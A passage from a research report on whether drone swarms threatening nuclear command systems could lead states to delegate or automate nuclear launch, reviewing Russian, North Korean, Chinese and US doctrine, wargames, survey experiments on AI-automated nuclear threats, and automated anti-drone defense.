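| Weapons of mass destruction | Use against Russian or allied territory | Also covers Russian forces and facilities abroad |
| Disruption of the nuclear response | Actions against critical state or military sites | Essentially unchanged |
| Conventional aggression | Threat to the "very existence" of the state | "Critical threat" to the sovereignty or territorial integrity of Russia or Belarus |
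| Massed air and space attack | Not included | Reliable data on a massive launch and on its crossing of Russia's border |

The last condition, the new one, covers "strategic and tactical aircraft, cruise missiles, unmanned, hypersonic and other aerial vehicles." Putin had already named drones when he previewed the change on 25 September 2024, according to the Arms Control Association's *Putin Previews Changes To Nuclear Policy*.

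The wording does not fit drones well. A ballistic missile launch can meet the older condition before the missiles reach Russia, but the condition covering aircraft and drones also requires them to cross the border. That requirement makes sense for cruise missiles and for bombers, which may take off on a training flight and turn around. A propeller drone that has just crossed the border from Ukraine, however, may still be more than two hours from Moscow. The drones in Operation Spider's Web never flew across the border, because trucks had carried them into Russia. That attack arguably fit the condition on disrupting the nuclear response more closely.

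The doctrine sets no number for "massive." The word describes quantity, so the condition would apply to massed drones as much as to a swarm, and Ukraine's attacks may have met it already. Russia's defense ministry said it shot down 337 Ukrainian drones in a single night in March 2025, and Russia did not use nuclear weapons. The five conditions only make nuclear use possible, and the doctrine's principles include uncertainty about its scale, time and place, so an adversary cannot treat the text as a set of rules that Russia will follow.

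The condition closest to decapitation applies when an adversary's actions affect critical infrastructure whose loss "would disrupt response actions by nuclear forces." It does not specify a weapon, so a drone attack on a command center or a warning radar could have qualified since 2020. It refers to infrastructure, not people, so it is unclear whether killing leaders would count if the command system still worked.

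Both versions reserve the decision on nuclear use to the president, and neither explains who would decide if the president were dead. Perimeter exists for that situation, but neither version mentions the system. The 2024 text adds a principle of centralized command over nuclear use, including for weapons outside Russia, which probably means those in Belarus. Russia's public position is therefore the opposite of predelegation, though it may have made other arrangements in secret.

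### The longer list of dangers

Russia's doctrine lists the military dangers that nuclear deterrence is supposed to counter separately from the conditions for nuclear use. A danger is less serious than a condition, since Russia says only that it might grow into a threat. Armed drones were already on the list of dangers in 2020, before the full-scale invasion of Ukraine.

The wording has become broader, however. The CNA translation of the 2020 text refers to "unmanned combat aerial vehicles." *Fundamentals of the State Policy of the Russian Federation* (2024), a translation by the Russia Maritime Studies Institute at the US Naval War College, refers to "attack drones of various basing." The new wording seems to cover uncrewed boats, which Ukraine had used to sink Russian warships in the meantime.

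The Eurasia Daily Monitor's *Russia Updates Nuclear Doctrine, Lowering Threshold for Use of Nuclear Weapons* counts ten dangers in the 2024 text, of which four are new:

- new or larger military alliances that bring their infrastructure closer to Russia
- attempts to isolate part of Russian territory
- attacks on environmentally hazardous sites
- large military exercises near the border

Russia also added anti-satellite weapons to an existing item on missile defense and strike systems in space, and this addition is more clearly linked to nuclear command than the four new dangers are.

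### Fear or manipulation

Grajewski (2024), in *Russia's Updated Nuclear Doctrine Isn't a Blueprint for Weapons Use*, connects the doctrine's condition on massed attack to the threat of a decapitating strike on Russia's leaders, a threat she says has long preoccupied Putin. But she thinks the doctrine is mainly a tool for manipulating adversaries. Its vague wording lets Russia present many kinds of Western action as possible triggers without committing itself. She argues that Putin probably would not study the clauses in a real crisis.

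A government can exaggerate a fear it also has, and Grajewski thinks the doctrine reflects real vulnerabilities. Attacks on leaders or command systems could make a crisis much harder to manage, and precise conventional weapons can now do some of what once required nuclear ones. She also suspects that the classified versions from before 2020 contained similar language. If so, the published changes are better evidence of what Russia wanted others to hear in 2024 than of any new fear.

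The timing supports the argument about manipulation. Russia published the doctrine two days after news broke that the United States would let Ukraine fire long-range American missiles into Russia. *Russia Changes Its Nuclear Doctrine* (2024), from the Polish research institute PISM, calls it another attempt to intimidate NATO. The Eurasia Daily Monitor reports that two Russian experts, Dmitry Suslov and Dmitry Trenin, described the goal as making Western politicians negotiate out of fear of nuclear war.

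PISM thinks some of the new provisions may also respond to the growing abilities of drones. But it reads the condition on massed attack as meaning a major strike on Russia's nuclear arsenal and leadership, far beyond anything Ukraine could carry out. It notes that Moscow had not used nuclear weapons in response to drone strikes deep inside Russia.

*The Evolution of Russian Nuclear Doctrine* (Kaushal and Dolzikova, 2025), a RUSI study funded by US European Command, gives the most detailed evidence that the underlying fear is real. It argues that since about 2017 Russian officers have worried increasingly about American "counterforce", meaning attacks on an enemy's nuclear weapons. In the scenario these officers describe, a regional war with NATO begins with a massed air and missile attack. One typical Russian estimate has 1,100 to 1,300 aircraft and 1,500 cruise missiles attacking in five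 or six waves. Other authors add hypersonic weapons and drones. The attack would suppress Russia's defenses and destroy some of its mobile missile launchers, and accurate American nuclear missiles could then strike harder targets.

Drones have only a supporting role in this scenario, as in Johnson's theory. The officers seem less afraid of losing every weapon than of having too few left to be sure of inflicting unacceptable damage. According to the study, discussion of this kind of attack in Russian military journals increased between 2019 and 2023, with a sharp rise after 2020. These articles were written for professionals, so they are better evidence than a speech. However, General Sergei Karakaev, who commands Russia's land-based strategic missiles, wrote in one of them that the danger was still distant.

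Kaushal and Dolzikova then look for costly measures. Russian submarines armed with cruise missiles now spend nearly the whole year near American coasts, which occupies much of Russia's small fleet of quiet submarines. Russia also prioritized new nuclear weapons that could get around American defenses after a first strike. Some former US officials think the submarine patrols are mainly for prestige, but Kaushal and Dolzikova answer that occasional patrols would bring as much prestige at a lower cost. This is reasonable, although Russia might also want submarines there for an attack of its own. In any case, the patrols are a response to American missiles that could reach Moscow in minutes, and they would not help stop a drone.

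*Russia's Nuclear Deterrence Put to the Test by the War in Ukraine* (Minic 2025), a study from the French institute Ifri, reaches a more hostile conclusion from many of the same journals. Minic accepts that Russian leaders see Western support for Ukraine as an indirect war, which might be the first phase of a short "disarming" and "decapitating" NATO operation. But he thinks the doctrine serves above all to protect Russia's expansion at its neighbors' expense by discouraging the West from helping them. He also traces the condition on massed attack partly to Russia's general military doctrines of 2010 and 2014, which predate Ukraine's drone campaign and already included the massive use of drones and precision weapons as a feature of modern war.

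According to Minic, Putin cited Ukrainian drone attacks on Russian bomber bases when he suspended Russia's participation in New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic nuclear weapons, in February 2023. Putin said the West had assisted the attacks, which took place two months earlier. By suspending its participation, Russia gave up information about American forces. But Russia had already refused American inspections in August 2022, before the attacks, so the drones were at most one reason and may have been a pretext.

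Russia's air defenses are better evidence that its leaders worry about drones specifically. In January 2023, photographs showed short-range Pantsir systems on the roof of the defense ministry in Moscow, and reporters later found more of them on towers around Putin's residence at Valdai. They can shoot down drones and cruise missiles, and Russia needed them at the front. Their placement suggests that Russian officials think drones could reach the country's leaders, but any government at war would try to protect its president, so it isn't evidence that they expect to lose the ability to retaliate.

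There is therefore fairly good evidence that Russia fears a large American air and missile attack on its nuclear forces. Drones are a small part of that fear, and there is much less evidence that Russia fears decapitation by drones alone.

### Russian warnings in autumn 2026

In late September 2026, Russia sent NATO a diplomatic note about Kaliningrad, the Russian territory between Poland and Lithuania. According to *Russia Sends Nuclear Warning to NATO as Tensions Rise in the Baltic* (2026), a Reuters report in The Moscow Times, Russia said it would be ready to use its entire arsenal, including nuclear weapons, if NATO countries tried to isolate the region. It also raised the possibility of striking "decision-making centers" in NATO countries "right from the outset" of a conflict, which would be a kind of decapitation strike. The quoted passages do not mention drones or any threat to Russia's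 own command system.

ABC News' *Russia warns NATO of a possible nuclear response* (2026) reports that Russian embassies claimed to have information about a planned air and naval blockade. NATO denied that it was targeting Kaliningrad. Kremlin spokesman Dmitry Peskov said that Russian diplomats were only reminding "hotheads in Europe" of Russia's policy documents. His account is partly accurate, since the 2024 doctrine lists the isolation of Russian territory as a danger. But a blockade would meet the conditions for nuclear use only if Russia treated it as conventional aggression that critically threatened its sovereignty or territorial integrity.

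Putin repeated the general message on 1 October at the Valdai Discussion Club, an annual forum. *Putin vows Russia will respond with 'all weapons at our disposal'* (Hyatt, 2026) quotes him as saying that nobody can be sure nuclear weapons will never be used, and that in a war with NATO Russia would face "an adversary twice our size." Putin presented nuclear weapons as an advantage that offsets this difference. His quoted remarks express a fear of losing a conventional war and do not concern decapitation.

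The warning most closely related to massed drones came on 23 November in a law journal article by Dmitry Medvedev, the former president who is now deputy chairman of Russia's Security Council. According to the Russian state outlet Vesti, he argued that if a massed attack with non-nuclear air and space weapons could cause technological, environmental or social disasters, it effectively raises the question of using nuclear weapons preemptively. Medvedev seems to have combined two separate parts of Russia's nuclear doctrine. Massed attack is one of the doctrine's conditions for nuclear use, but damage to hazardous sites is listed only as a danger, and the published text never mentions a preemptive nuclear strike.

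Medvedev also wrote that Ukraine and NATO had "already created situations" in which Russia considers a nuclear strike, according to *Putin ally warns NATO has crossed Russia's nuclear strike red line* (Sanders, 2026). But he added that Russia had so far seen no "direct necessity" to use nuclear weapons. The Institute for the Study of War, an American research group, assesses that the Kremlin uses such statements to get the West to press Ukraine to stop its drone and missile strikes, according to a summary on the Ukrainian site vlasti.net.

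That interpretation fits the evidence well. Medvedev has limited power and often makes nuclear threats. His article appeared the week after Putin, Trump and Xi Jinping signed a declaration that a nuclear war must never be fought. Ukraine's drones seem to be one reason for the warnings, but mainly because of the damage they do in a conventional war. Medvedev also admitted that Russia saw no need to respond with nuclear weapons, which undercuts the idea that a massed drone attack would automatically cross Russia's nuclear threshold.

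### North Korea's law on automatic retaliation

North Korea has made the most explicit threat to answer a decapitation strike with nuclear weapons. Its parliament adopted a law on nuclear forces on 8 September 2022. The law gives Kim Jong Un sole authority over nuclear weapons, but if an attack endangers the command system, it requires a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately" under a plan decided in advance. Another article allows nuclear use if a nuclear or non-nuclear attack on the leadership or the nuclear command has begun or seems imminent.

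The North Korean law does not mention drones or swarms, but it covers non-nuclear attacks of any kind, so a swarm that endangered the command system would count, as would a missile or a team of commandos. South Korean policy is the more obvious reason for the law. In 2016 South Korea announced a plan to attack North Korea's leaders if the North used nuclear weapons, and the next year it created a special forces brigade for such missions. North Korea's fear is more believable because an enemy openly planned to kill its leaders with conventional weapons.

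Nobody outside North Korea knows whether it has an automatic system. The plan could involve equipment like Perimeter or sealed orders for missile commanders to fire if they lose contact with the capital. Such orders would be predelegation and would need no new technology. A poor state with few sensors would also struggle to tell an attack on its command system from a power cut or a communications fault. The law is a useful deterrent even without a system behind it, because an attacker cannot safely assume that the threat is empty.

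North Korea added its nuclear policy to the constitution in September 2023. The amendment made the policy harder to reverse on paper, but it took little effort and did not show that automatic retaliation would work. In April 2024, state media described an exercise in which units practiced a counterattack using a nuclear management system called "nuclear trigger." Exercises take more effort than laws and may expose weaknesses, but state media chose what to report, and a drill in which orders arrive normally does not test what happens when the leader is dead.

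In October 2024, North Korea accused South Korea of flying drones over Pyongyang to drop leaflets and ordered artillery units near the border to prepare to fire. South Korean prosecutors later charged the country's former president, Yoon Suk Yeol, over drone flights that they said he had ordered to provoke the North. The drones were few and did not attack anything, so they hardly tested the North's law promising automatic retaliation. Still, they showed that uncrewed aircraft could fly over Pyongyang and that North Korea's government could treat this as something less than a decapitation strike.

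### China's move towards launch on warning

China's government says it will never use nuclear weapons first, so unlike Russia, it has not published a list of conditions for using them. The best evidence of its fears comes from Chinese military writing and from what it builds.

In 2013 the Academy of Military Science, the Chinese military's main research institute, published an edition of *The Science of Military Strategy*, a textbook for officers. It warned that the United States could use fast, long-range conventional weapons against China's nuclear missiles and leave China less able to retaliate. It also said that China could launch its own missiles after confirming that an enemy had fired nuclear missiles at it but before those missiles landed. The textbook is less authoritative than a government decision, but it shows that officers already took the problem seriously.

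More recent private discussions seem to have been similar. A former US defense official told Kaushal and Dolzikova about unofficial talks in which Chinese officers listed signs that the United States was becoming better able to target Russian nuclear forces: more accurate submarine-launched missiles, conventional precision weapons, better surveillance and greater computing power. Drones could contribute to the surveillance, but the officers did not single them out. The officers were also discussing Russia's forces, not their own, and the account relies on one official's memory.

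China has acted on these concerns with expensive construction. Since 2021, analysts have used satellite images to identify about 320 new missile silos in three fields. The Pentagon's annual reports on the Chinese military describe work on an "early warning counterstrike" posture, a form of launch on warning. The December 2025 edition estimated that China had loaded more than 100 missiles into the new silos. It also reported that Chinese infrared satellites could detect a missile launch within about 90 seconds and alert a command center a few minutes later.

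Silos are fixed and easy to see from space, so a state that fears a first strike has a strong reason to be able to launch the missiles in them quickly. China may have had other reasons for building them, such as overcoming American missile defenses or matching the status of its rivals. The warning system is a response to missiles rather than drones, since infrared satellites would be unlikely to notice small propeller aircraft. By Acton's reasoning, though, launch on warning would also make any drone damage to China's radars more dangerous.

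Chinese writing on swarms is mostly about how to use them and how to defend ships and bases against them. Classified documents may discuss swarms as a threat to nuclear command. In the public record, China's move towards launch on warning is evidence that it fears for its ability to retaliate, but not that it fears swarms.

### American concerns about Russia and China

The first Trump administration's 2018 *Nuclear Posture Review* said the United States might use nuclear weapons after a "significant non-nuclear strategic attack," which could include an attack on nuclear forces, command and control, or early-warning radars. This language resembles Russia's condition on attacks that disrupt its nuclear response, and neither names a particular weapon. Grajewski thinks Russia deliberately borrows such language from Western documents so that it can point to them when criticized.

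The Biden administration's 2022 review was more specific, calling for better protection of NC3 against cyberattack, attacks in or from space, and electromagnetic pulse. That passage did not mention drones. The 2026 studies by Edelman and Hays likewise emphasize missiles, space weapons and digital weaknesses.

In 2025 the Congressional Budget Office estimated that the United States would spend $79 billion over ten years to modernize nuclear command, communications and early warning. The total is weak evidence of a new fear, because much of the equipment is decades old and would need replacing anyway. It also does not distinguish between threats, since a new command aircraft, for example, would help after a missile strike, a cyberattack or a drone attack on a fixed command center.

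American officials worry about drones near military bases. General Gregory Guillot, who was responsible for defending North America, told senators in February 2025 that there had been about 350 drone detections over some 100 military installations in the previous year. His main concern was a lack of clear authority and equipment to stop them. Many such sightings may be hobbyists' drones or false alarms, and a hostile drone may only be taking photographs.

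In August 2025, two months after Spider's Web, the Pentagon created a joint task force to speed up its defenses against small drones. The task force serves bases of every kind, most of which have no part in nuclear command.

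## Experiments, wargames and surveys: how people respond to the danger

Doctrine shows what governments want others to hear, and real crises are too rare to show what leaders would do if they expected to lose command of their nuclear weapons. Researchers have therefore tested parts of the problem with volunteers. In the most relevant wargame, many players who learned that an enemy could cut off their nuclear command became more cautious about using nuclear weapons, but some teams handed launch authority to lower commanders or machines. Survey experiments in Britain suggest that people may be more willing to give in to a nuclear threat if a computer would carry it out, which would give governments another reason to automate. None of these studies tested a swarm attack on nuclear command.

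### A wargame about losing command

*Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) used a wargame about cyberattack to test whether weaknesses in NC3 push leaders towards nuclear use. The 580 players, in 115 teams, included naval officers, officials, academics, students and technology workers, and 16 percent said they had nuclear expertise. Each team acted as the cabinet of an imaginary nuclear-armed country, with one player as head of state and others as ministers and advisers.

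The teams faced two crises with an equally strong neighbor. In the first, the neighbor took over a disputed border region and hinted at nuclear use. In the second, it invaded, mobilized its nuclear forces and considered using them first. Teams wrote a plan for each crisis, but nobody played the neighbor, so the teams never saw how it would respond.

Schneider and colleagues randomly varied which side could hack the other's nuclear command. A hack was very likely to succeed and would stop the victim from launching nuclear weapons for an unknown length of time. Vulnerable teams did not know how to fix the weakness. The researchers deliberately made the threat extreme. A real hack would be unlikely to work this well unless the victim had a very centralized system with few backups.

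| What the team knew | Put nuclear forces on alert in the first crisis | Used nuclear weapons in the second crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Only the enemy's command was vulnerable | 41 percent | 21 percent |
| Both sides' command was vulnerable | 38 percent | 11 percent |
| Only their own command was vulnerable | 28 percent | 0 percent |
| Neither side's command was vulnerable | 28 percent | 0 percent |

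None of the teams with only a vulnerability used nuclear weapons, though they should have been the most likely to do so if fear of losing command made people launch early. They were also the least likely to go on nuclear alert in the second crisis. Many of their players (60 percent in the first crisis and 48 percent in the second) said the vulnerability had made them more restrained about nuclear use.

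Each group averaged fewer than 30 teams, so only about nine teams in total used nuclear weapons. If the ability to hack the enemy had made no difference, there would be about a 1 in 500 chance that all nine came from the half of teams that had it, so that pattern is probably real. The absence of launches by vulnerable teams is less conclusive. A group of 28 would have about a 24 percent chance of no launches even if each team had a 5 percent chance of launching, which would be a very high risk of nuclear war.

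Some players held back because they doubted that their weapons would work. One wrote that, because of the enemy's hack, "we didn't think we'd be able to" launch. But the launch-or-wait model assumes that leaders can still launch now and may not be able to later. If a swarm were approaching a command post, leaders might have a few minutes when their orders would still get through. The game is therefore a weak test of the pressure to use nuclear weapons before losing them.

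### Delegation and automation in the game

Vulnerable teams looked for other ways to ensure they could retaliate, and many turned to predelegation or automation. One team planned to "emphasize dead hand orders to our strategic nuclear forces." Another wanted to protect its command system by moving it to an "autonomous level."

A team in the first, milder crisis made the most dangerous plan. It authorized lower-level commanders to retaliate with nuclear weapons against either a nuclear attack or a successful attack on the command system, and planned to tell the enemy it had done so. Under those orders, a hack that killed nobody could have started a nuclear war. North Korea made a similar threat in a 2022 law.

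Another team planned to declare that every nuclear site, including submarines, could launch by itself if the country suffered a nuclear attack or lost the war. The team put the word "announce" in quotation marks, so it may have been planning a bluff. A bluff would avoid the danger of an unauthorized launch, but an enemy that believed it might still raise its alert level.

These plans support one step in the argument about swarms, that leaders who doubt their command system will loosen control over their weapons. The support is limited because the evidence comes mainly from what teams wrote, which does not show how much more often vulnerable teams delegated than secure ones. Delegating was also easier for players than for Eisenhower, because they did not have to trust a real officer with a nuclear weapon or live for years with the risk of an accident.

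### The temptation to attack an enemy's command

Teams that could hack the enemy's nuclear command usually did so once the crisis became severe. In the second crisis, 82 percent of these teams used the hack when their own command was secure, and 92 percent did when their own command was also vulnerable. A little over 30 percent of the teams that were not given this ability still wrote such an attack into their plans.

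Mutual vulnerability restrained some teams in the first crisis. Among teams with a secure command, 45 percent used the hack, about twice the rate among teams that were vulnerable themselves. But this restraint disappeared when the enemy invaded. Some vulnerable teams gave their own weakness as a reason to attack, hoping to delay a nuclear strike they might be unable to answer.

In the second crisis, 43 teams described plans to destroy the enemy's nuclear weapons. Twenty relied on the hack, 19 combined it with other attacks such as air strikes, and only four planned to attack without it. One team intended to hack the enemy's command, destroy its nuclear weapons with conventional attacks and then force it to surrender.

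Schneider and colleagues blame overconfidence. The instructions described both sides' hacks with almost the same uncertainty, yet players tended to trust their own and play down the enemy's. A government with a drone swarm could similarly overestimate what its drones could do to an enemy's command system. The greater danger would then come from the state planning the attack, whereas theories of decapitation mostly concern the state that fears one.

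However, players often chose the hack because they thought it was covert and less likely than an air strike to cause escalation. A drone attack on a command post would be much harder to hide, so players might be slower to order one. Attacking was probably also easier because there was no opponent, so no team had to deal with the consequences.

### Threats that a computer would carry out

A government might automate its nuclear forces to make its threats more believable, as well as to survive a decapitation strike. The reasoning comes from the game of chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws away the steering wheel can no longer swerve, which puts pressure on the other driver to do so. A leader who hands the launch decision to a computer gives up control in a similar way, because the computer would carry out the threat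 even if doing so were suicidal.

In *Delegating Destruction*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) tested this idea in three survey experiments. Participants read about a crisis in 2030 in which Russia, still led by Putin, has invaded Estonia. The United Kingdom is obliged to help defend Estonia, a fellow NATO member. Putin warns NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces there.

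The researchers compared three versions of the warning:

- **Ambiguous.** Putin tells NATO not to attack and points out that Russia's sensors could detect it, but does not mention nuclear weapons.
- **Explicit, under human control.** Putin says Russia will immediately launch at least one nuclear weapon at NATO targets in Britain and elsewhere in Europe. He would make the final decision.
- **Explicit and automated.** Putin makes the same threat, but an AI system would launch the weapon if Russia's sensors detected a NATO attack. British and American intelligence agencies confirm that the system is on.

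In the first study, 800 members of the British public read the ambiguous warning, and then about half read each of the explicit ones. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025), an earlier version of the work, reports that explicit threats had a large effect. The share of participants who thought Russia would probably use a nuclear weapon if NATO attacked rose from 35 percent after the ambiguous warning to 56 percent after an explicit threat. Support for attacking Russian forces fell from 54 to 45 percent.

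Automation added to this effect. Participants who read the automated threat put the chance of Russian nuclear use 12.3 percentage points higher than those who read the human-controlled one. Of those who read the automated threat, 20 percent strongly opposed crossing Putin's red line, compared with 10.9 percent of the other group. But between 42 and 47 percent of participants still supported military action after an explicit threat.

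### Weaker results in the second and third studies

The wording of the first study may have exaggerated the effect. Participants read that "a computer—rather than Putin" would make the final decision, although a real system might let a leader override the launch. Schwartz and Horowitz removed that sentence and the matching one about Putin's control for the second study, which surveyed about 1,060 members of the public. Participants still found the automated threat more believable. They were also somewhat less willing to cross the red line, but this difference was not statistically significant.

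The third study tested 117 members of Parliament (MPs), who read all the versions. They put the chance of nuclear use at about 39 percent whether Putin or a computer controlled the launch. But they were about nine percentage points less likely to support crossing the red line when the threat was automated, a difference of roughly ten MPs. On the full seven-point scale, opposition rose by only 0.18 points.

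| Effect of automation, compared with human control | Public, first study | Public, second study | MPs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived chance of nuclear use | 12.3 points higher | Higher | No significant difference |
| Willingness to cross the red line | Lower | Lower, but not significantly | About 9 points lower |
| Perceived chance of an accidental launch | More than 13 points higher | Higher | No significant difference |

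Oddly, the MPs became more willing to back down without thinking a nuclear attack was more likely. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs may have been less sure of their estimates for an unfamiliar system, and nobody can negotiate with a computer. An MP who thinks the risk is about 39 percent but could be much higher might be more cautious than one who is confident of 39 percent. The MPs may also have thought that an unprecedented automated threat would make a retreat easier to explain to voters. The study did not test either explanation, and with so few MPs the result could be partly due to chance.

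The public thought an automated system was more likely to launch by mistake. That is a reason not to build one, but a government trying to frighten an enemy might welcome the belief, since the enemy would have more to fear from a long crisis. The MPs did not share the public's view. Schwartz and Horowitz think the MPs may have assumed that a country would test such a system carefully before turning it on.

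Schwartz and Horowitz had also expected automation to increase the public backlash against the country making the threat. In the first study, however, automation did not significantly increase the public's perception of Russia as a threat, its support for military spending or its opposition to nuclear disarmament. They suspect that any explicit nuclear threat, automated or not, pushes these attitudes close to their limits. Without additional backlash, automation looks more attractive to a leader who has already decided to make a nuclear threat.

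### From coercion to decapitation

In these experiments, Russia uses automation to protect a conquest, an offensive use that Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) distinguish from the defensive purpose of Perimeter in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*. The experiments therefore do not show that a government afraid of decapitation would automate, but they suggest that it might gain some other benefit by doing so.

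How much credibility automation adds would probably depend on the kind of attack. A threat to retaliate after a nuclear attack is already fairly believable, so automation would add little. A threat to answer a conventional drone attack with nuclear weapons is harder to believe, because carrying it out would start a nuclear war. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that automation could make threats of nuclear retaliation for non-nuclear attacks more credible, but they did not test this. A government worried about conventional swarms might find automation tempting for this reason.

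Participants also had better information than a real adversary would. In the scenario, intelligence agencies had confirmed that the system was on. In reality, analysts still argue about how automatic Perimeter is, four decades after it entered service. Schwartz and Horowitz expect uncertainty to weaken an automated threat, though they think even a small chance that the system is on could have some effect.

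The experiments measured what people in the threatened country would do, so they provide no direct evidence about whether a leader would build the system. A leader might refuse to give up personal control even if the threat would work. The results for MPs are the most relevant to how another government would respond, but they are also the least consistent. They suggest that automation would add some leverage, but not enough to make adopting it an obvious choice.

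### A wargame with uncrewed weapons

A 2020 wargame by RAND looked at uncrewed and autonomous weapons more directly, in a conventional war between China on one side and the United States and Japan on the other. An account by the Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese organization, describes how the fighting escalated:

1. The United States hacked a Chinese aircraft carrier and cut it off from China's AI decision system. The ship was not very modern, so this had little effect.
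2. China's AI ordered a single destroyer to blockade one Japanese port. The American players could not see the point, and the blockade failed.
3. China began unrestricted submarine operations and sank an uncrewed Japanese cargo ship.
4. The United States and Japan sent aircraft to hunt the submarines, and China shot down uncrewed ones.
5. The United States and Japan sank a Chinese submarine with a crew aboard, causing the first deaths.
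6. China fired missiles at the American and Japanese fleets, which withdrew with casualties.

China may have thought that sinking an empty ship and shooting down empty aircraft carried little risk, because nobody died. But its opponents responded by killing a submarine crew. A state might make the same mistake by destroying an uncrewed warning satellite or an unstaffed radio relay. Nobody would die, but the victim could see this as the start of an attack on its nuclear command.

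RAND concluded that escalation is less likely when humans make the decisions and machines do most of the fighting. Humans can stop to think, and losing machines creates less pressure to retaliate than losing people. Escalation is more likely when machines make decisions that put human crews in danger, as they did on the Chinese side. However, the American and Japanese approach left China with the initiative, which gives governments a military reason to hand more decisions to machines.

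RAND reported that the speed of autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation. In the Sasakawa account, misunderstanding seems at least as important as speed, since the American players had time to consider the blockade and still could not interpret it. RAND also found that players changed how autonomous their weapons were to signal resolve. The American and Japanese players put their ships' missile defenses in fully autonomous mode during an exercise, but China only watched. Such a signal may fail to impress an enemy and still leave the sender with less control.

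The game did not include nuclear use, and no comparison group played the same crisis without autonomous weapons. It helps identify how escalation might happen, but it cannot show how likely escalation is or how much of it autonomy caused.

### What experts expect

Surveys of specialists cover more technologies, but they record opinions rather than behavior. For *Emerging technology and nuclear security*, Onderco and Zutt surveyed 85 experts and interviewed 14 decision-makers. They concluded that emerging technologies destabilize nuclear deterrence by increasing nuclear risk. According to *Emerging Technology and Nuclear Security*, a summary of their October 2020 presentation by VCDNP, a disarmament research center in Vienna, the great majority of experts considered cyber weapons, AI and hypersonic weapons destabilizing, with hypersonic weapons the most disruptive.

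That summary gives the number of experts as 427, which may be how many the researchers invited. If so, only about a fifth replied. People already worried about new weapons may have been more likely to answer.

In *Weapons of Mass Distortion*, Favaro (2021) asked experts to score ten technologies for how likely they were to push a crisis involving Britain past the nuclear threshold. The experts were most concerned about technologies that distort information, such as faked video and false satellite signals, because they were feasible and potentially very harmful. They were less concerned about technologies that shorten the time to decide.

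Favaro's result need not conflict with Onderco and Zutt's finding about hypersonic weapons, which are alarming mainly because of their speed. The two groups of experts answered different questions about different lists. Favaro's result is more relevant to drones. Most drones are slow, so they are more likely to confuse leaders, for example by damaging a warning radar, than to leave them with only minutes to decide.

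A more recent study by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit, also emphasizes the quality of information (NTI 2025). It interviewed 32 experts after NTI's advisers became concerned that keeping a "human in the loop" might be necessary but not enough, because new technologies can make the information that humans rely on less trustworthy. A president with full authority can still make a terrible decision if half the sensors have failed and the rest disagree.

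Both surveys also predate Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine and the drone campaigns that followed. Experts might rank the dangers differently now.

### The missing experiment

None of these studies told participants that a swarm could destroy their command system and then measured whether they would delegate or automate. More recent work has mostly been about AI. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes crisis games from early 2023 that varied what players knew about a rival's use of AI. The European Leadership Network, a security research group, cites an exercise on the risks of adding AI to nuclear command and calls for more wargames designed as experiments.

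The cyber wargame is the best substitute, because it did vary a threat to nuclear command. Some of its results should apply to swarms. Players who doubted their command system wanted another way to retaliate, and they would probably want one whether the threat came from a hacker or a drone. But a hack and a swarm differ in ways that could change how people respond:

| | Hack in the wargame | Swarm attack on command |
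|---|---|---|
| Visibility | Covert, at least at first | Explosions and wreckage |
| Effect on leaders | They lose contact with their forces | They may also die |
| Duration | Unknown, possibly short | Long, if the equipment is hard to replace |
| Defense | No known way to fix the weakness | Shelters, interceptors and relocation |

Some of these differences, especially the threat to the leaders' own lives, would make a swarm more frightening. Others would make it less frightening, because a government that can shoot at drones and move its president has alternatives to delegating launch authority. The net effect is hard to predict without a test.

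A good test would give every team the same crisis and vary only the threat to its command: none, a hack, nuclear missiles or a swarm. It would let teams choose safer responses, such as moving leaders or adding communication links, so researchers could see whether people delegate only when they have no alternative. It would also need a live opponent who could see some of these measures and decide whether to strike first. Without one, the experiment could not test the theory's most doubtful claim, that a rival will mistake protection for preparation to attack.

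Such an experiment would be expensive. Suppose 10 percent of teams would delegate launch authority without a threat to their command and 20 percent would do so with one. Researchers would need about 200 teams in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that difference at the usual level of statistical significance. With four groups and five players per team, they would need about 4,000 people, almost seven times as many as Schneider and colleagues recruited.

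A survey could measure individual choices with only 800 people, the number in Schwartz and Horowitz's first study. But survey participants are less attentive than wargame players. When Schneider and colleagues gave both groups the same scenario, 97.5 percent of the players answered questions about it correctly, compared with 73 percent of the survey participants. A survey also leaves out the arguments within a cabinet. In one of Schneider and colleagues' games, a player acting as head of state who wanted to use nuclear weapons reported being "overruled and impeached" by the rest of the team.

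Language models could play thousands of rounds at little cost. But when researchers gave national security experts and language models the same fictional US-China crisis, they found considerable agreement as well as significant differences in behavior. Researchers could use models to find flaws in a scenario before people play it, but how readily the models delegate authority would be weak evidence of what a frightened cabinet would do.

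## Proposals and rules for automated response

The speed and number of drones in a swarm give governments a strong reason to automate the guns and jammers that protect a command post, but only a weak reason to automate the launch of nuclear weapons. A government that fears decapitation by drones could take four different steps:

1. Automated defense, in which machines detect incoming drones and fire at them without waiting for a person to approve each shot.
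2. Automated warning and decision support, in which software combines sensor data, judges whether an attack is under way and may suggest responses.
3. Predelegation, in which people still decide whether to launch, but leaders have authorized them in advance.
4. Automated launch, in which a system orders nuclear retaliation without any further human decision.

### Automated defense against drones

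US soldiers in the Middle East had at most two minutes to respond to incoming drones. In that time, a crew working by hand can engage four drones if each takes 30 seconds. If 40 drones arrive together, the base needs ten such crews or a system that can engage a drone every three seconds.

Drones might destroy a command post within minutes, but they could not destroy missile silos or submarines that quickly, so surviving leaders could take hours or days to decide whether to order nuclear retaliation.

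A mistake by an automated defense also does far less harm than a mistaken nuclear launch, but it could still make a crisis worse, for example if the defense shot down a crewed aircraft. During the invasion of Iraq in March 2003, a US Patriot air defense system classified a returning British Tornado jet as an incoming missile. Its crew accepted the classification and fired, killing both airmen. Britain was an ally and treated the loss as an accident, but a rival that lost an aircraft near a nuclear command post during a crisis might not see it that way.

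Repeatedly shooting down a rival's reconnaissance drones could also lead it to assume that an attack is coming, because states use these drones to check whether one is being prepared. Automated defenses could also react to each other. Many interceptors are small drones, so one side's system might mistake a group of them for an attack and launch its own interceptors. Both governments would then see what looked like an attack, though neither had ordered one.

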